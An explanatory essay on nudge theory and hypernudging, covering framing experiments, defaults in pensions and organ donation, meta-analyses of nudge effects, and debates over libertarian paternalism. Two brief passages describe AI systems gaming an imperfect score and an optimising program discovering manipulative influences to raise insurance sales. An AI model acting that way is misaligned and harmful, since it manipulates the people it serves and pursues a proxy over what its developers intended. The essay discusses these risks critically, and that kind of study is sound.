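# Nudge theory, hypernudging and the critique of algorithmic manipulation

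## The behavioural research behind the idea of a nudge

The central claim of nudge theory, a body of ideas in behavioural economics, is that small features of how a choice is presented, such as the order of dishes on a counter or a pre-ticked box on a form, shift behaviour in predictable directions even when the options and their prices stay the same. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea famous in *Nudge* (2008). They proposed that governments and employers use it to help people save, eat and insure themselves better.

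Critics concluded from the same research that if presentation influences people's choices predictably, a firm can use it against its own customers. Software that keeps adjusting the presentation to each user, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls a "hypernudge", might do this better than any shop. Researchers who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend also worry about manipulation, but they have mostly started from how these systems learn, and much less from the psychology of the user.

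### A choice that someone has to arrange

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, imagined a cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the dishes affects what customers take. She has to put the dishes in some order, and she can choose the one that leaves customers best off, choose at random, or maliciously choose the one that will make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein retold the story in *Nudge*, with schoolchildren and a director called Carolyn, and added the option of arranging the food so that the children take what they would have taken on their own. But it is hard to say what "on their own" means if what the children take depends on the order.

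In the story, Carolyn raises or lowers the consumption of many foods by as much as 25 percent by moving them. Carolyn is fictional, as her creators acknowledge, so the figure is not evidence. Garnett, Marteau and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with real diners, reported in *Order of Meals at the Counter and Distance Between Options*, that tracked 105,143 meal selections in two college cafeterias at the University of Cambridge. Without the diners' knowledge, staff swapped the vegetarian and meat dishes every week, or every month in some terms, so that each took a turn at the front of the line.

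In the first college, where the two dishes were 85 centimetres apart, their order made no reliable difference. In the second, where they were 181 centimetres apart, putting the vegetarian dish first raised the vegetarian share of sales from about 18 to about 23 percent (a relative rise of 25 percent) when the order was swapped weekly, and from about 16 to 22 percent when it was swapped monthly. The researchers then moved the second college's dishes closer together, to 67 centimetres, and repeated the weekly swaps. This time, putting the vegetarian dish first lowered its share from 22.7 to 18.5 percent. A further round of monthly swaps produced no overall difference.

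The arrangement of dishes can matter a good deal, though a designer may wrongly guess which dish it will favour. Garnett and colleagues suspect that a longer gap makes the second dish more effort to reach, or harder to see, but they could not explain why the reversal failed to repeat. The caterer must still choose some arrangement. "All cafeterias and restaurants have a design that 'nudges' people towards something," Garnett told the University of Cambridge.

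### The rational chooser and the experiments against it

Economists had long worked with a model of the person on whom such details should have almost no effect. In the rational-actor model an agent has consistent preferences (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and attaches a number, a utility, to each possible outcome. Faced with uncertain options, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total:

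expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The rational-agent model is less demanding than caricatures of it suggest. A rational agent may love cake and hate exercise. The agent's forecasts may also be wrong, as Thaler and Sunstein point out, so long as the errors do not run in a systematic and predictable direction. But the model does exclude a preference that reverses when the same options are described in different words.

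The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spent much of the 1970s collecting evidence that people's judgments err in just such predictable ways. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) described three heuristics, mental shortcuts that give a quick answer without working through all the information. People who rely on representativeness judge how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles the class. For example, they might decide that a shy, tidy man is a librarian without considering how many librarians there are. People who rely on availability estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they may think homicide is more common than suicide because they hear more about it. In anchoring, people start from whatever number is at hand and adjust it, typically by too little.

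Tversky and Kahneman thought these shortcuts were economical and usually effective, but that they led to systematic errors. A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure from a stated standard of good reasoning or choice. If people's mistakes were random, they would roughly cancel out across many customers, and a seller could not use them. But when most people make a mistake in the same direction, a seller or anyone else can plan around it.

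The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A. A second group of 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die, while programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C.

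But A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Describing the outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved cut support for the certain outcome by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation, prospect theory, keeps the general form of the expected utility formula but changes both the values and the weights. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, using a function v, and multiply these values by decision weights w(p), which differ from the probabilities themselves. The function v flattens out in both directions, so the step from 0 to 200 lives saved feels larger than the step from 400 to 600. In the first version, v(200) is therefore more than a third of v(600), and the sure rescue looks better than the gamble. In the second version, the reference point has moved, and every outcome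 counts as a loss. Losing 400 lives feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so the certain loss looks worse than the gamble. The weights strengthen both preferences, because people tend to underweight moderate and high probabilities short of certainty.

Other researchers have questioned the problem's wording. David Mandel suggested that the effect arises largely because readers can take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, reran the problem with precise wording, and the effect survived. A subtler objection is that the sure option mentions only survivors in one version and only deaths in the other. Michael DeKay and a co-author traced part of the effect to this mismatch in 2024. FORRT's *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists DeKay's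 2026 follow-up with 1,697 participants, in which framing effects persisted even when the descriptions were matched and complete. The atlas entry for the original paper, FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, lists four replications, all successful, one of them with more than 7,000 people. I think the effect is real, but some of its famous size comes from the phrasing.

Whether the disease problem exposes a mistake is less clear than it looks. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that such reversals are not necessarily irrational, and that here it is not obvious which of the two preferences a person should give up. Another of their problems leaves less room for doubt. They asked 150 people to make two choices side by side: a sure gain of $240 or a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. The commonest pair, which 73 percent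 picked, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Only 3 percent picked the opposite pair. Yet the arithmetic favours the 3 percent:

| Pair | 25 percent chance | 75 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, risky loss | win $240 | lose $760 |
| Risky gain, sure loss | win $250 | lose $750 |

When 86 other people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. The error persisted when small sums of real money were at stake, with 60 percent choosing the worse pair.

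Tversky and Kahneman also observed that people with a definite preference are normally unaware that another frame would have produced a different one, and would wish their preference not to depend on the frame. They ended by remarking that adopting a frame is "an ethically significant act" when it changes how people experience the consequences.

### What counts as a nudge

Thaler and Sunstein used these findings to develop a vocabulary for design. They call the way options are arranged, described and preset "choice architecture", and the person responsible for it a "choice architect". Choice architects include doctors who describe treatments, officials who lay out ballots and parents who explain schools to a teenager. Most choice architects do not realise that they are.

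Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way" without removing any options or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge. Banning junk food is not, because it removes an option. Taxing sweets and offering a large payment for eating salad are not nudges either, because they change economic incentives.

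The boundary between nudges and other interventions is less clear than these examples suggest. In a footnote, Thaler and Sunstein concede that hiding the sweets in an obscure corner means people need more attention and effort to get them, and they count such measures as nudges only if the added burden is small. If the longer counter in the Cambridge cafeteria worked because diners would not walk an extra metre for meat, then it too worked by requiring extra effort, though very little. Whether a burden is small enough for a measure to count as a nudge is a matter of judgment.

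The definition of a nudge does not require it to be good for anyone. Steering people towards what they would judge better for themselves, while leaving them an easy way out, is a separate doctrine that Thaler and Sunstein call libertarian paternalism. In their chapter *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and John Balz (2012) mention choice architects with other aims, such as menu designers who use bold print to promote dishes about to spoil, and ticket sellers who add travel insurance to a booking unless the customer removes it.

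A nudge need not be intentional. An employer who pays staff every two weeks instead of every month may unintentionally lead them to save more, because twice a year three pay cheques arrive in one month. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents that shop and shortlist on people's behalf. It also identifies nudges by their effects, whatever the motive. Frey and Ethayarajh studied more than six million product listings on the marketplace Etsy and found that, after ChatGPT's release, the text became markedly more informative about whether an AI agent would select the item. Some sellers may have intended this, while others may only have copied listings that sold well.

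### Fast and reflective thinking

To explain why nudges work, Thaler and Sunstein borrow a distinction from psychology between two kinds of thinking. The Automatic System, as they call it, is fast, effortless and unconscious, and people use it when they duck from a ball. The Reflective System is slow, effortful and deliberate, and people use it to multiply 411 by 37. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people's first answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but a moment's checking shows that it costs 5. They explain framing in the same way, because a patient who hears that 90 of 100 people survive an operation rarely stops to restate this as 10 deaths.

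The distinction between two systems of thinking has limits as a theory. It combines several contrasts (fast and slow, unconscious and aware, effortless and effortful) that need not coincide. Thaler and Sunstein's own example of the chess master, whose instant judgments are excellent, shows that fast thinking is not always biased. The distinction also gives little help in predicting which kind of thinking will settle a given choice, and prospect theory explains the framing results without it. The two-system distinction is most useful as a rough description of when people check their first answer.

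### Two research communities and two models of manipulation

Two groups of researchers have since studied what happens when the choice architect is a machine. One group works in AI ethics, the study of the harms AI does to people and groups, which draws largely on law, philosophy and social science. These researchers ask, for instance, whether a hiring program discriminates, or whether an app's design tricks its users into giving up their data.

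Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and it draws largely on machine learning and decision theory. A typical worry is that a developer will train a system to maximise a measurable score that imperfectly reflects what the developer wanted, and the system will achieve a high score by doing something nobody asked for.

Each field has its own model of manipulation, and the travel insurance example shows the difference. In the first model, someone exploits a known human weakness. A manager who has learned that customers tend to leave a ticked box ticked has the box ticked in advance. In the second, an optimiser finds whatever influence raises its score. The firm sets a program to maximise insurance sales per visitor by varying the wording, order and timing of the offer and keeping whatever sells. The program may well end up ticking the box, and it may also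 find an influence that psychologists have no name for. Neither result requires anyone at the firm to know about cognitive biases.

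## How much choice architecture changes behaviour

Defaults have the strongest evidence of any nudge. A default is the option that takes effect when a person does nothing, such as buying travel insurance when the box is already ticked. Researchers disagree far more about other nudges, such as reminders, labels and messages about what the neighbours do. The size of these effects matters to anyone who fears that firms or software can steer people by the same means.

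### Why people keep the option they start with

In a 2003 article on organ donation, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein offered three explanations for why people tend to stick with defaults: effort, implied advice and loss aversion. All three can apply to a new employee whose employer pays part of her wages into a pension unless she objects. To leave the scheme, she has to find the form, think about a subject she may find dull or worrying, and send the form back, while staying in takes no work. She may also read the default as advice, reasoning that her employer would be unlikely to have chosen it if it were bad for most staff.

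Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Once an employee is in a pension scheme, membership becomes her reference point. Leaving would mean losing a future pension and gaining some pay now, and she feels the loss more strongly. Had she started outside the scheme, loss aversion would have discouraged her from joining, because joining would have meant losing pay.

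If a default works as advice, it should lose its effect on people who distrust whoever set it. But if it works because switching takes effort, it can keep people in an option they dislike, and a designer can strengthen it by making the opt-out form longer.

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American employer that switched from asking new staff to sign up for its pension plan to enrolling them automatically. Participation among new hires rose from 49 to 86 percent, according to Frey and Ethayarajh. The options on offer stayed the same. But many of the new members kept the low contribution rate the company had preset, so the default influenced how much people saved as well as whether they joined.

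Automatic enrolment can raise participation while lowering total saving, as an example with invented contribution rates shows. Suppose that people who sign up on their own save 6 percent of their pay, and that everyone the company enrols stays at 3 percent. Average saving across all new hires would be 0.49 × 6, or about 2.9 percent of pay, under the old rule, and 0.86 × 3, or about 2.6 percent, under the new one. Participation would rise by 37 percentage points, but a designer who counted only enrolments would miss the fall in saving. The example exaggerates, because real employees did not all stay at the preset rate.

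A well-chosen default can change behaviour more than financial incentives do. Frey and Ethayarajh recount that in Denmark, automatic contributions to retirement accounts were far more effective than tax subsidies, which produced about one extra cent of saving for every dollar spent.

### Organ donors on paper and in hospitals

Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Some read that residents there were not organ donors unless they signed up, and 42 percent agreed to donate. Others read that residents were donors unless they opted out, and 82 percent stayed donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79 percent agreed. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can explain little of the gap. Because 79 percent is so close to 82 percent, the results suggest that the opt-out default pushed few people into donation and that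 the opt-in default held back people who would have agreed if asked.

Their comparison of European countries found an even larger gap in consent to organ donation. In the four opt-in countries, consent ranged from about 4 percent in Denmark to 28 percent in the Netherlands. In the opt-out countries, it ranged from 86 percent in Sweden to 99.98 percent in Austria. The Netherlands, with a population of under 16 million, had mailed more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but its consent rate did not change.

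People have often misread these percentages. The blogger Jason Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, criticises the psychologist Dan Ariely for presenting them as the share of people "willing to donate". In an opt-out country such as Austria, the figure (99.98 percent) counts everyone who has not filed an objection, including people who have never thought about donation or do not know that the rule exists.

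Registered consent does not always lead to a transplant. Families may object, doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, and there may be no suitable recipient. Johnson and Goldstein also examined actual donations between 1991 and 2001. After allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, they estimated that an opt-out default raised the rate from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, or by about 16 percent. That increase would save many lives, but it is much smaller than the gap in registered consent. An earlier team, using 1999 figures and more countries from Eastern Europe, estimated an increase of 56 percent.

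In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies of countries over time. They concluded that rates of consent, organ donation and transplantation are all higher under opt-out rules, but that the default is one factor among many.

Actively registering as an organ donor seems to matter a lot. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England for 2010 to 2012, when hospitals recovered organs from medically suitable, brain-dead potential donors 33 to 44 percentage points more often if the person had registered. A likely reason is that a grieving family can learn what the patient wanted from a deliberate registration, but very little from a failure to opt out.

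### The shrinking average

Defaults are only one tool, and policymakers wanted to know how well nudges work in general. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, tried to answer with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. They gathered 447 effects from 212 publications and expressed each one on a common scale:

d = (average outcome with the nudge − average outcome without it) ÷ standard deviation

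The pooled estimate was d = 0.43, or 0.43 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ on the outcome. In *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) quotes the comparison that a treatment with an effect of this size on intelligence would add about six and a half IQ points.

Published studies may overstate how much choice architecture changes behaviour because of publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones. If twenty teams test a reminder that does nothing, about one will find a statistically significant difference by luck. If only that team publishes, readers won't know that the others found no such difference.

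Publication bias also inflates effects that are real. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) could estimate by how much because two organisations that run nudge trials for public bodies in the United States gave them a complete record of 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that nudges in academic journals raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for those in the complete record.

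The academic studies were also much smaller, with 484 participants on average against about 10,000. Dung notes that their typical minimum detectable effect was 6.3 percentage points, against 0.8 in the larger trials. By the usual convention, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, which implies that an estimate must reach about 4.4 points to count as significant (6.3 × 1.96 ÷ 2.8). If a nudge truly adds 1.4 points, such a study can report a significant benefit only if chance inflates its estimate at least threefold. A journal that prints only significant results will then print only exaggerated estimates of the benefit, even if every researcher is honest.

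In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), behavioural scientists forecast the results of a set of nudge trials. They expected an average gain of 4.98 percentage points, but the actual average gain was 1.61. Even the most experienced forecasters overestimated by 2.2 points.

Mertens and colleagues found signs of publication bias in their own data. They calculated that the average effect would fall to 0.31 if the bias was moderate and to 0.08 if it was severe, but they kept 0.43 as their headline estimate. Three teams of critics objected. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combined two kinds of correction. One estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published than non-significant ones. The other tests whether imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones,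 as they will if small studies need a large estimate to get published. The combined model weights each correction by how well it predicts the data.

| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | Corrected d, most precise estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information (for example, clearer labels) | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure (for example, defaults) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
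| Assistance (for example, reminders) | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Maier and colleagues' "no evidence" means that, for all nudges together, the data did not settle whether the average effect was zero. They compared how well two hypotheses, an average effect of zero and an average effect other than zero, had predicted the data, and the two did almost equally well. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study with several results, the data favoured an effect by about three to one. The evidence pointed towards an average of zero for information and assistance nudges. It was inconclusive for structure nudges, where the plausible range for the average effect ran from zero to 0.43.

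*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022) found that the low end of the distribution was missing, probably because of publication bias. According to Dung, Mertens and colleagues disputed none of the substantive objections in their reply.

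### One number for very different nudges

The corrections rest on assumptions too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91 percent of the effects in the data are positive, whereas the corrected models imply that true effects are positive and negative about equally often. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. If the curve centres near zero, about half of it must lie below zero, so under these models the missing negative results must have gone unpublished. The published data also fit an alternative in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire.

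Both models also estimate that true effects vary widely, so the nudges that work can have sizeable effects even if the average across all nudges is zero. The positive half of a bell curve centred on zero has an average of about 0.8 standard deviations. Replication Index calculates averages of 0.26 and 0.44 for the positive halves of the two models it examines. Using a method that does not assume a bell curve, it estimates an average of 0.37 for positive results, with a wide margin from 0.14 to 0.60.

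This means many individual findings can still be right, but it is little help to an official choosing a nudge. An average over successes is useful only to someone who can tell in advance which nudges will succeed. The complete record that DellaVigna and Linos studied is a better guide because it doesn't require guessing about missing results. The average effect in that record was small but above zero.

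In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) estimate that p-hacking may have offset as much as 54 percent of the exaggeration that selective publication caused in the nudge data. P-hacking is the practice of reworking a study until its result becomes significant. Repeating a whole experiment until it gives a significant result by chance always makes the published record more exaggerated. Small adjustments, such as dropping a few outliers, instead tend to produce results that are barely significant. When journals publish little except significant results, these marginal findings are smaller than the lucky ones and lower the published average, though they do not make the individual studies any more trustworthy.

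The deeper problem is which effects the average includes. The largest effect in the dataset, d = 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Diners ate more, but many finished the plate and so recorded the same maximum, which shrank the standard deviation and inflated d. The effect on calories in the whole meal was about 0.80. Replication Index also questions whether serving people more food is a nudge. Data Colada, a blog by methodologists, used the same meta-analysis as a typical example in criticising meta-analysis as a whole.

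Sorting nudges by type is more informative, though the estimates are imprecise. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) reports an average d of 0.58 for defaults and 0.27 for highlighting information. The figure for defaults is based on only 14 effects and has a margin of error from 0.17 to 1.00. Szaszi and colleagues saw no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges, except for defaults. At the low end, letters comparing a household's electricity use with its neighbours' cut consumption by about 2 percent.

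More recent meta-analyses have examined narrower types of nudge, but their results are still uncertain. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) pooled 89 studies of messages that tell people about others' health behaviour. It found a small benefit that disappeared after correction for publication bias. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (2026) examined nudges that prompt clinicians to talk with patients about the patients' goals for treatment. On average, these nudges roughly quadrupled the odds of such a conversation, but the odds ratio in a new study would probably fall anywhere between 0.37, a marked reduction, and almost 47. None of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias.

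### The charge that nudging distracts from reform

Some critics think that even effective nudges can do political damage. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, behavioural scientists who had long shared the outlook they criticised, argued in 2022 that their field had led policy astray by looking for solutions in the individual (the "i-frame") and neglecting the system of laws, prices and institutions in which individuals act (the "s-frame"). On this view, attention to the pension enrolment form draws attention away from how much employers and the state should contribute. In their book *It's on You* (2026), they extend this criticism to corporations, which benefit when the public blames individuals for problems such as obesity and climate change.

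The historian Trevor Jackson made this type of criticism in the *New York Review of Books*, writing that a decade passed without meaningful action on climate change or inequality, "but a lot of calorie counts got displayed". Sunstein replied in November 2026, in *Nudging and Its Discontents* (Sunstein, 2026), that the office he ran in the Obama administration had issued more than 2,000 regulations, most of which had nothing to do with nudging. He wrote that nobody thinks governments should only nudge, and that one can support both graphic warnings on cigarettes and heavy cigarette taxes. He saw no reliable evidence that nudges crowd out stronger measures, and said he had not seen it happen even once in North America or Europe.

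The record of regulations fairly answers Jackson's claim that nothing was done. It is a weaker answer to Chater and Loewenstein, because a nudge could reduce support for a tax even if everyone who designs nudges also favours the tax. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein reported in 2019 that participants in experiments were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a green-energy default. But choices in an experiment differ greatly from votes in a legislature, and nobody has shown that a nudge stopped an actual reform. Dung adds that the distraction depends on how effective officials and the public believe nudges are. If so, news of nudges' disappointing average effects might reduce the distraction.

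### What small effects mean for critics of manipulation

The claim that firms control their customers through the layout of a page requires large effects, and for most kinds of nudge the evidence does not show them. Other objections do not depend on large effects. Dung argues that the harm of a nudge does not shrink as fast as its benefit when the nudge is weaker, in reply to the suggestion that weaker nudges are less harmful because they interfere less with people's choices. If it is disrespectful to try to bypass someone's reasoning, a failed attempt is still somewhat disrespectful. Secrecy is also objectionable whether or not the method works. Critics who object to the attempt can therefore accept that average effects are small, but they should not then describe the public as helpless.

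Small effects can also add up. A shift of 1.4 percentage points among 23 million people changes the behaviour of about 320,000 of them. Frey and Ethayarajh cite nudges in the Dominican Republic that raised tax revenue by $184 million in 2018. A company with millions of customers and almost no cost per message can profit from an effect that an individual customer would never notice.

A firm that tests many versions of an offer can choose the most effective one instead of settling for an average nudge, and it gains more from testing when the effects vary widely. The government trials measured the effects of reasonable ideas tried by competent people, not of nudges selected through a long search. Experiments on personalised influence can test whether software can carry out that search separately for each person.

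*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they are thinking quickly or carefully or have been told about the nudge. This counts against the more pessimistic versions of the critique. If the finding holds generally, it should be much easier to get willing savers into a pension than to sell people something they have decided against. The pre-ticked insurance box would then be most dangerous to travellers who have no view about insurance and are in a hurry to finish the booking.

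## The case for libertarian paternalism and the dispute over true preferences

If defaults have most influence on people with no settled view of their own, it is hard to say what a well-meaning planner should steer them towards. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, gave the fullest early answer, alongside the shorter paper that introduced the cafeteria. By a planner they mean what *Nudge* later called a choice architect. Their argument has four steps:

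1. People often make choices that they would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and full self-control.
2. Someone has to arrange many of these choices, and any arrangement affects what people pick.
3. An arrangement that people can cheaply opt out of coerces nobody.
4. So planners should choose the arrangement that makes people better off.

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure "better off" as objectively as possible. In *Nudge* (2008), they aimed to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". The later standard gives much more weight to the chooser's own judgment, and most of the dispute is about whether planners can meet it.

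### Whether the biases are errors

Thaler and Sunstein call it "obviously false" that people always choose in their own best interest. Their best evidence comes from pensions. Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler asked employees to bring in their retirement portfolios, then showed them the range of incomes they could expect from three unlabelled portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the other two copied the average and the median choices of colleagues. Only 20 percent preferred their own portfolio to the median one. Because the employees judged the portfolios themselves, the researchers did not have to decide what was good for them.

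The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer doubts that many of the famous biases are errors. He thinks researchers often hold people to the wrong standard, treating a shortcut as a poor substitute for a full calculation even where the shortcut does better. He and Daniel Goldstein found that German students beat American students at judging whether San Diego or San Antonio was larger. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and chose it for that reason. Gigerenzer also argues that people can respond sensibly to a frame. A doctor who says that 90 percent of patients survive an operation, rather than that 10 percent die, may be hinting that it is a good idea.

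This is a good defence of the patient, and of the new employee who treats a default as advice. It is a much weaker defence of the people who picked the worse pair of gambles in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a mistake that nobody made once the sums were done. A dishonest speaker can also exploit the habit of taking hints. The ticked insurance box works on travellers who reasonably assume that the airline recommends what most people need.

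### What a planner cannot avoid

A pension plan needs a default for employees who never return the enrollment form. Thaler and Sunstein argue that no law of nature requires these employees to save nothing, and conclude that the anti-paternalist position is incoherent.

Ivanković and Moles (2025) point out in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* that this conclusion does not follow. Influence is unavoidable, but paternalism is not, because a cafeteria director can order the dishes at random or to make money. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised a related objection in 2010, arguing that an influence somebody designed differs morally from one nobody planned. They were concerned with autonomy, by which they meant people's control over their own evaluations and choices. A designer who steers people by using flaws in their decision-making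 reduces that control, even with kind intentions, whereas someone who offers them reasons does not. Whether the designer also manipulates them is a separate question.

Ivanković and Moles reply that the difference nearly disappears when the planner can reliably predict the effects of every arrangement. They imagine an expert manager who designs a cafeteria to promote healthy food and loses her job after customers protest. Her replacements, who don't know how layouts affect customers, choose almost the same one by chance. A second expert then takes over, recognizes the layout's effects, and is happy to leave it alone. It is hard to see why customers could complain about the first expert but not the second.

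However, a planner who knows little about the effects can decline to experiment. The reversal in the Cambridge cafeteria and behavioural scientists' overoptimistic forecasts suggest that many planners are in this position. The unavoidability argument therefore applies best to planners with very good data. As Ivanković and Moles acknowledge, it also does not establish which way planners should steer people, so a director who wants to sell more cake can use it too.

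### How easy it is to leave

In November 2026, Sunstein still called Riccardo Rebonato's book the best book of criticisms of nudging. Rebonato denies that nudges really preserve freedom of choice, because people may have a formal right to opt out and still be unlikely to use it.

Defaults make this objection hard to dismiss. Thaler and Sunstein suspect that defaults stick mainly because of inertia, but they add that the explanation does not much matter for their purposes. It does matter a great deal for the claim that opting out takes little effort, because insofar as automatic enrolment works through inertia, it most affects the people least likely to fill in the form to leave.

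Thaler and Sunstein suggest that a planner who cannot measure welfare directly should choose the default that the fewest people opt out of, on the grounds that those who stay must be reasonably satisfied. But some people may stay only because they haven't found the opt-out form.

### A saver who stays at 3 percent

Suppose an employer enrols a new employee, Ana, in a savings plan with a default contribution of 3 percent of her salary. She leaves the rate alone, but she would also have left a 6 percent default alone. Which default makes her better off, as judged by herself?

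In the method implied by *Nudge*, the planner works out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The planner removes the effects of the person's errors and satisfies whatever preference remains. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) adopts Hausman's name for this method, preference purification.

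Ana ends up with a rate of 3 when the default is 3, and a rate of 6 when the default is 6. Purification assumes that if she made no errors, she would choose the same rate whatever the default. But her behaviour is consistent with that rate being 3, 6 or 10, and with there being no such rate at all. Alignment researchers later faced a similar problem when they tried to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

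Ana may have decided on 8 percent and lost the form, or she may wrongly believe that experts recommend 3 percent. In either case, a planner who knew the facts could correct the error and recover her preference. But she may have read everything and still be torn between money now and money at seventy. Moving from 3 to 6 percent would cost her $100 a month. At a return of 4 percent a year after inflation, the extra saving would grow to about $114,000 over 40 years. Even if Ana were a perfect reasoner and knew this at once, she would still have to decide how much to give up now for her old age.

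Infante and colleagues imagine a character called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. Otherwise he has the feelings of Joe, an ordinary man who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on the counter. If SuperReasoner weighs everything and finds neither option better overall, he still feels drawn to the more prominent one, and he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. So a choice can be free of error and still depend on the display, in which case removing Joe's errors will not reveal which display he would want.

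They argue that purification treats a human being as an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, which the shell distorts before they are expressed. Nobody has explained the psychology of this agent. Identifying it with the Reflective System does not help much, because reflective thinking may have evolved to assist faster thinking, and there is no obvious reason it would have a complete set of preferences of its own.

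Two choices can be inconsistent without it being clear which one is wrong, as an experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler shows. Students who had just received a coffee mug put a median value of $7.12 on it when asked to sell. Students who were choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't prove that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

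Sunstein and Thaler had come close to conceding this in 2003. They wrote that if the arrangement of food in a cafeteria strongly affects what customers select, the customers' true "preferences" do not formally exist. They meant this as an argument against anti-paternalism, but it works equally well against promising to satisfy those preferences.

Another reading of the standard avoids the problem. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, recalls a story from *Nudge* in which Thaler takes a bowl of cashews away from his dinner guests and they thank him. The guests had wanted to stop even while they were eating, so nobody needs to reconstruct a hidden preference. But this reading covers only people who recognise that their self-control has failed. It leaves out a man who eats a fatty diet for years and thinks it sensible, though he is just the sort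 of person Thaler and Sunstein want to help.

### Later endorsement, active choice and clear mistakes

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied that many cases are easy. Edna, a professor, always meant to join her university's pension plan and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Mary's case is harder because she likes and keeps whichever health plan is her default, whether it is cheap and basic or expensive and comprehensive. Sunstein admits that Mary's own judgment cannot determine which default to choose, and that the planner must consider her welfare directly. He thinks the "as judged by themselves" standard is still useful because it rules out any nudge whose result people dislike afterwards.

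But people's later judgments can also depend on context. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) discusses Sunstein's example of a patient who agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses the benefits. Shortly before surgery, the patient might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Similarly, Ana might be content with 3 percent, become dissatisfied after using a retirement calculator, and be content again when the rent is due. Sunstein himself raises a more serious worry, recalling that the hero of Orwell's *1984* ends up loving Big Brother. A firm that reshaped its customers' tastes to fit its products would easily pass a test of later endorsement.

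Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people want help with self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70 percent said they had some issue with self-control. Sugden objects that the question opened with the statement that many people believe they have such issues, and that it counted any issue, however small. He would rather count the people who restrain themselves when they get the chance. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers, customers locked about 3,000 accounts a week using a "panic button" for taking a break. That is roughly 0.1 percent of customers a week, though the yearly figure would be nearly 6 percent if nobody used the button twice.

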